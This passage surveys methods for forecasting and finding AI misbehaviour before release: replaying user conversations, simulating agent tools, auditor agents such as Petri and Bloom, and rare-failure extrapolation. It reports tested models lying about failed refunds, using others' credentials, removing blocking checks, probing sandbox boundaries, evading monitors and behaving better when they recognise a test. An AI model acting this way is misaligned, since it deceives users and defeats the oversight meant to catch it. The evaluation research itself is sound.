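A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product; for example, the browser tool may respond differently. It can also be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the testers drew their sample. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated these errors by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users.

Let $r(5.4)$ be the real rate of a behaviour, $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it replays its own. Then

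$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side compares the forecast with the real rate. Only the conversations differ in the first fraction on the right, so that fraction isolates the change in what users ask. The second fraction keeps the model and the source of the conversations the same, so it isolates fidelity error, which is the error caused by the simulation's lack of realism.

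Suppose GPT-5.4's real rate of misbehavior is 20 in 100,000, but the measured rate is 10 when it replays its own conversations and 15 when it replays GPT-5.2's. The simulation halves the rate, and using the older conversations then raises it by half. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is a quarter below the real rate, which is smaller than either error alone.

Most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4 came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a company can fix errors caused by its own software, unlike those caused by users changing their habits.

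Sampling more recent conversations might reduce the other error. The rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under a single model than they did between that model and the next. The researchers had sampled over long periods and now think the latest weeks might have been a better choice. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during those periods, so changes in users' habits may not explain all of the variation.

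### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a question about a lease does no harm, but if the refund shop replayed its old chats with a working refund tool, it could pay customers twice. OpenAI had the same problem with Codex, its coding agent, which can edit files, run commands and send requests over a network. A single task may involve hundreds of these steps. Testing whether an unreleased model leaks data or deletes files could cause real harm if the model had access to live systems.

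The researchers therefore had a second model invent the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 Codex sessions of OpenAI's own employees and gave this simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical command, including errors such as a failed connection;
- a copy of the project's files as they were at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands;
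- a database of tool responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To check how realistic the simulation was, they showed GPT-5.4 the start of a session with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons without the extra help and in 49.5% with all four kinds.

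GPT-5.4 was also the simulator in this test, so a different kind of judge, or a stronger one, might still find differences. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with GPT-5.4 and found rates of misconduct similar to those in the real sessions. This is better evidence that the differences don't matter for the forecasts.

OpenAI used an earlier version of this test in its safety review of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly always in minor ways. The new model sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

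### Do models take a replay for a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised one. They gave separate copies of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Monitors also read GPT-5.2's written reasoning and counted how often it mentioned being tested for alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), and how often it discussed how the model might be graded or supervised.

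| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics exam) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

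Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. GPT-5.2 mostly recognized the written tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column doesn't show how often a model suspects a test on its own, because the researchers asked it directly. The comparison also leaves out the challenging prompts, which come from real conversations and might look just as natural. Replay is being compared here with artificial tests, and OpenAI notes that many of its tests already use real traffic.

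The replayed conversations in the table all come from ChatGPT. Replays of coding agents depend on simulated tools, and OpenAI warned in a later post that inconsistent responses from these tools can reveal that an environment is artificial, even when the task comes from real use. If an agent saves a file and the simulator then reports that the file doesn't exist, the agent has reason to suspect a test. OpenAI expects newer models to get better at spotting such mistakes, so a simulator that was realistic enough for GPT-5.5 may not be for later models.

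### Rare failures and long conversations

Suppose a new model fails disastrously once in ten million conversations. The chance that a replay of one million conversations includes at least one such failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%$$

The test would miss the failure more than nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, OpenAI would have to replay 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten of these failures daily. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and it still uses adversarial tests for rare, serious failures.

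Testers could replay more of the conversations likely to cause failures, then give each one less weight when estimating the failure rate, as engineers do with dangerous cut-ins. This works only if old conversations can trigger the failure. If the new model can send emails and the old one couldn't, few old conversations will include a request to send one.

The simulation also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would respond. Suppose a new model encourages a user's risky plan a little more than the old one did. Over ten turns, the user might become much more convinced, and the model might go along with her. This effect can't build up in a replay, because the new model's reply always follows earlier replies from the more cautious old model. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. That is a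 reason to keep the method simple for these 20 behaviours, but it doesn't rule out harms that develop slowly.

### Forecasts for later releases

By July 2026 OpenAI was publishing forecasts from this method with a release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would break the rules on harassment. To predict changes, OpenAI compared simulations of the old and new models, so that errors common to both would tend to cancel. It forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health (from 0.03% to 0.02%). It used a lenient significance test, under which up to one comparison in ten would show a change by chance.

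Results on the challenging prompts differed from those in the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of acceptable replies on sexual content was almost the same as GPT-5.5's (94.8% against 94.4%), but its share on gore was lower (70.8% against 80.0%). Gore was not among the significant changes in the simulation. Both results can be right, because a model can get worse at rare, difficult requests without much effect on ordinary traffic. OpenAI judged that the rate of sexual content was still low and released the model.

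The same document reports a median fidelity error of only 1.2, so the simulation had improved. But the software changes also prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic. The company said it would prioritize such checks in future. Without them, publishing a forecast makes a developer no more accountable than publishing any other test score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. Monitors flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misconduct about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that drop might be because the monitors missed more of Astra's misconduct. The system card also reports that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other alignment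 tests, so the improvement may still be largely real.

### Consent, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and software removed names and other identifying details before the tests. The forecasts therefore apply best to the conversations that remain. People who opt out may ask about different things, and the model may make different mistakes with an uploaded contract than with a typed question. Removing details can also distort the results, and in April OpenAI suspected that this had caused some false reports of fabricated facts.

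All the results in this section come from OpenAI. Its employees designed the method and ran the tests, and its models graded the replies. Outsiders can read the registered forecasts, but they can't see the private conversations needed to check the real rates.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work at OpenAI, tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, from users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their conversations be published without their names. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with rates from private traffic.

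WildChat was less accurate than recent private data but still useful. For the three models in the main study, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to the real one. Some individual errors were much larger than the averages. Of Sheahan and Carroll's predictions, 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

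Outside testers usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without that reasoning, the grader's average error for deception and similar behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the rise may be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest increase for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, perhaps because a confident answer can look the same whether or not the model had doubts.

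Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging which replies were misaligned. The ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, OpenAI's o3, gave nearly the same order but could share the bias.

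WildChat was much less useful for behaviours in agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, where errors were about 37 times as large as for other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Outsiders who want to test agents by replay would need public records of longer tasks, including the files and tool responses, from people who had agreed to share them.

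## Auditor agents: automated search for rare misconduct

Replaying old conversations is a poor way to find a failure that occurs once in ten million of them. Testers can instead set up situations in which they expect the failure, but doing this by hand is slow because someone has to invent each situation, build the tools the model will use in it, hold the conversation and read the transcript. An auditor agent is a language model that does most of this work. It plays the user, makes up the tools' responses, and tries something else when the model under test behaves well.

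In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues describe in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). That October, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source auditor that other researchers can use to roughly reproduce the results.

### An audit of a failed refund

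A tester gives Petri a seed instruction, a short description of a situation and what to look for. The refund shop might write: "Find out whether the bot claims that a refund went through when it failed. Play a customer with a valid claim to 60 euros, and make the refund tool return an error."

The auditor writes the bot's standing instructions and invents two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. It then plays the customer and asks for the refund. When the bot calls the refund tool, the auditor writes the tool's response, an error message for a payment service outage. Suppose the bot apologises and tells the customer that the refund failed. The auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different version, in which the customer says she is boarding a plane and only needs a yes or no, and the error appears near the end of a long log. This time the bot says yes and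 tells her that her 60 euros are on the way, even though the refund failed.

Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript. It first picks out the important passages, here the error and the bot's last reply, then writes a summary and gives scores from 1 to 10. Anthropic found that the judge made up far fewer details when it had to quote the evidence first. Petri comes with 36 scoring dimensions, including deception of the user, and testers can add their own. A high score is only a reason for someone to read the transcript, because the bot may have lied or may have overlooked an error in a long log, and the shop would fix these two faults differently.

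Early versions of the auditor either gave up after one refusal or pressed so hard that the result meant little, since Anthropic wanted to see what models do without being pressured. Anthropic partly fixed this by rewriting the auditor's instructions. People also still have to supply the ideas, because the models of 2025 were bad at inventing realistic situations from scratch. Once a tester has an idea, Petri saves a lot of time. Anthropic used it to rebuild an experiment in about 15 minutes, when the original had taken more than an afternoon.

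### What Petri found in 14 models

Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, to limit the influence of any one of them, so each tested model got 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best, with roughly equal results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning, mostly in extreme situations. All five of these tested models now have successors.

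Some models also blew the whistle when the auditor gave them a routine job at an invented company, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Models were more likely to report the company to outsiders when they had been working independently towards a goal, and when its leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. But some also tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which the files described as safe. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models were partly responding to how the story was told.

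Petri's average scores are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose only five of the 111 seeds give a model a reason to deceive the user, and the model does so in all five. Its average deception score, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be about 0.045, which looks harmless. If Anthropic added 70 seeds about other subjects, the score would fall to 0.028 without any change in the model. Anthropic therefore advises users to compare models with each other and give little weight to the absolute scores.

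The judges' reliability is another weak point. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, its scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 was more lenient than other judges towards OpenAI's models, and o4-mini tended to give a 1 or a 10. These comparisons are between models, so testers still need to check the judge's scores against their own reading of some transcripts, as Anthropic recommends.

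### Bloom turns a behaviour into a rate

Petri might show the shop that its bot can claim success after a failed refund, but not how easily the bot does this in other situations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second tool from Anthropic, released that December, which measures one chosen behaviour across many scenarios.

Bloom works in four stages. A model reads a description of the behaviour, for example "tells a user that a task succeeded when it failed", and works out what to look for. It then writes scenarios, such as a failed refund, a calendar invitation that never went out and a backup that stopped halfway. Next, it simulates the user and the tools in each scenario. Finally, a judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

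With 100 unrelated scenarios, this rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Bloom can also write fewer scenarios and vary each one, but this makes the margin wider.

Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out secret sabotage on instruction, resisting shutdown, and favouring oneself when acting as a neutral judge. In a test of the last behaviour, a model might be told that it wrote one of several similar abstracts and then asked to choose the best. Bloom ranked four Claude models on this bias in the same order as an earlier Anthropic test, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. When the researchers changed Bloom's settings, Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased, but the order of the other three shifted, especially when the researchers varied how much the evaluator reasoned.

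To test Bloom, the researchers planted faults in models, as Luong and Sanyal did in their regulated agents. They instructed each model to show one of ten odd habits, such as flattery or growing more cheerful as a conversation went on, and hid these instructions from the judge. Bloom clearly separated nine of the altered models from the unaltered ones. The exception was the model told to promote itself, because the unaltered model did so about as often.

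The choice of auditor made a large difference. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the altered model scored only about 1 point higher than the unaltered one for growing cheerfulness, while other auditors produced a gap of about 6 points. A low rate can therefore mean that the auditor was bad at provoking the behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues also checked the judges against people by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, though with so few transcripts the true value could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying Opus's mistakes. A rank correlation can't validate the cut-off at 7, because a judge that scored every transcript two points lower than people did would have a perfect correlation but report a lower elicitation rate. The researchers therefore compared scores grouped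 as low, medium and high, and found that Opus and people agreed best on the low and high ones.

Bloom suits behaviours like flattery, which are assessed by judgement. It is less suitable when the judge must work out whether a program runs or a proof is correct. The failed refund is easy to judge because the auditor wrote the error message, which shows that the payment failed.

### Why a discovery gives no rate in use

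In December 2026, OpenAI also described using auditor agents that change a task or its environment, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job, removed checks that were blocking their progress, tried to cross the boundary of an isolated environment to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user. Agents under test reached real outside systems in 2026, so testers need to isolate and monitor the environments where they provoke such behaviour.

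When a finding exposes a gap in OpenAI's tests, staff validate it and build a fixed test from it, which lets them compare model versions on the same task and criteria. Audits alone are less suited to this because an adaptive auditor holds a different conversation with each model, so a difference between two audits may be due to chance. The company can also check whether its monitors would have detected a failure provoked during an audit.

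A failure found in this way proves that the model is capable of it, but the transcript is little help in estimating how often it will happen. The refund bot lied when a payment had failed, the customer was in a hurry and an error was hidden in a long log. If each of these conditions occurs in 1% of chats, independently of the others, all three occur together in one chat in a million. But payments may fail mostly on sale days, when customers are in a hurry and the logs are long, and then the combination could occur in one chat in several hundred.

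An auditor that rolls back, rewrites and tries again doesn't choose its situations with known probabilities, so testers can't weight an audit's results to get a rate, as engineers do with dangerous cut-ins. The rule of three also doesn't apply to an audit that finds nothing, because 10,000 failed attempts by an auditor aren't a random sample of 10,000 customers.

The same caution applies to rates from automatically generated scenarios. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios, most written by a language model, and on average 47.1% of the episodes were unsafe. In one episode, an agent in a building-permit office saw that a fire inspection was still outstanding, but closed the file after the simulated user pressed it for three turns to finish the job. Like the forbidden-refund batch, these scenarios are deliberately hard, so they are more useful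 for comparisons than for estimating how often deployed agents misbehave. For example, agents did better on most kinds of risk when their instructions stressed the limits of their authority.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small batch

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the risk at deployment scale from a test batch of ordinary size. Their method uses the fact that a model can fail on a query it usually handles well. The chance of failure, which they call the query's elicitation probability, may be one in ten for one query and one in a million for another, but a single answer shows only whether the model failed that time.

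The direct way to measure how often a query produces a failure is to run it repeatedly, but rare failures require a very large number of runs. When the failure is one exact sentence, multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in it yields the chance that the model will write that sentence. Most of the experiments used this shortcut.

The researchers then fit a curve to the riskiest queries. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. They convert it to a score,

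$$\psi_n = -\ln(-\ln p_n)$$

which rises as the probability rises. For the ten highest scores in the batch, they fit a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top of many distributions. Solving for the probability gives a power law:

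$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{1/a}$$

with $C = e^{b/a}$. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the riskiest has one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold step in rarity, the next two values are 2.67 and 1.78.

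| Number of queries | Chance of failure on the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

None of the 1,000 test queries would be likely to fail in a single run, but the developer should expect that among 100,000 queries there is one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

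Many small risks can also add up, as false matches do in a search of a large face database. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers used small sets of queries to forecast the results for larger sets. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries from a set of 900, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of set sizes, 72% were that close.

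The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten.

The forecasts also worked for less hostile queries. The researchers gave a model up to 100,000 different standing instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no instruction in the small batch had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when developers most need a forecast.

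Small changes in the measurements can change the forecast greatly. In the example above, if the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a failure chance of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about one in 3,000 instead of one in 60. Fitting the line to ten queries reduces this sensitivity, but ten is still a small sample.

The assumption most likely to be false is that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ. People who want dangerous information will change their wording after a refusal, and a new feature will attract new kinds of request. An auditor agent's queries violate the assumption from the start, because the agent chooses each one in response to the last. A developer could come closer to meeting the assumption by drawing queries at random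 from recent traffic, as OpenAI does for replay, and running each one many times.

The researchers also never forecast beyond 1,000 times the size of their test set, and they checked the forecasts against generated queries instead of real use. A chatbot that answers billions of messages would need a much longer extrapolation from 1,000 queries. The researchers think the trend would continue, but checking that would be expensive.

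### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a model treats a test much like real use. To check this, researchers either ask the model to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, as Needham also describes, or search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI used both methods in its replay study. The second misses any model that suspects a test but doesn't write that down.

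In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker recalls first seeing a model remark that it was being tested in perhaps 1–2% of cases. OpenAI's o3 later made such remarks more often, and some alignment training at least doubled the rate. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that training against scheming cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% while its awareness of tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. This makes it hard to judge whether the training made the model more honest or just better at noticing when to behave.

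One way to separate these explanations is to change the model's awareness while keeping the test the same. According to the same wiki, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity patterns linked to the idea of a test. The model then mentioned a test in between 0% and 40% of cases, down from about 80%, and its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This is evidence that awareness made the model look better than it was, although suppressing these patterns may also disturb other parts of its behaviour.

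Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI studied models that often engage in metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or supervise them. It found that these models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The result somewhat surprised OpenAI, which suggests that it partly depends on what a model thinks a test is for. For instance, a coding agent may look for a way around a warning if it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle, but would stop if it thought the warning came from a real administrator.

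A tester therefore can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by assuming that every model behaves somewhat worse in production. OpenAI's tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models, since those that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production.

The problem may grow as models improve. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their abilities, so it doesn't arise only from training on alignment tests.

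### Making an audit look like ordinary work

Petri's first version gave a model many clues that it was being tested. Some messages had dates from 2024, before many of the models had finished training. The auditor also didn't write like a person, although its instructions told it to use lower case and make mistakes. It used "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a collection of real chats, and asked almost six times as many questions per message.

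Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to remove such clues. A second model now checks what the auditor is about to send and returns it for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Anthropic also added background to many of the seed instructions so that the auditor has less to make up. Together, the changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 47.3%. A reduction of that size would take a model from 40% of transcripts to about 21%. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness of testing to have fallen too, but has no firm evidence of this.

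Some clues have to stay because they are part of the task. For example, a test of whether the refund bot would misuse the shop's bank account has to give the bot access to the account, even if no sensible shop would. Anthropic distinguishes these clues from avoidable ones, such as a tool that contradicts itself.

Realism also had a drawback. To make opportunities for misconduct less obvious, Anthropic placed them later in the conversation and surrounded them with dull material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggest that some had missed the opportunity. If the auditor hides the refund error so well that the bot never reads it, the conversation no longer tests whether the bot will lie about it.

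The new version also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and Anthropic ran it on newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 had a high rate of deception, often because it did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned.

Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which runs the audit with the model's real standing instructions and the real software around it. Anthropic has combined Petri with Bloom and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation, to give outsiders more reason to trust its results. The combined tool, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, generates the seed instructions from a description of the behaviour. According to Meridian Labs, the judge also scores each scenario's realism and the model's awareness of the test, so testers can set suspicious transcripts aside. When Gupta and colleagues set such transcripts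 aside in their test of self-preference, the measured rate rose slightly.

Even a realistic audit has to be checked against records of real use, which only the developer has. In November 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under the pilot, Transluce staff are to spend six weeks at OpenAI assessing how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
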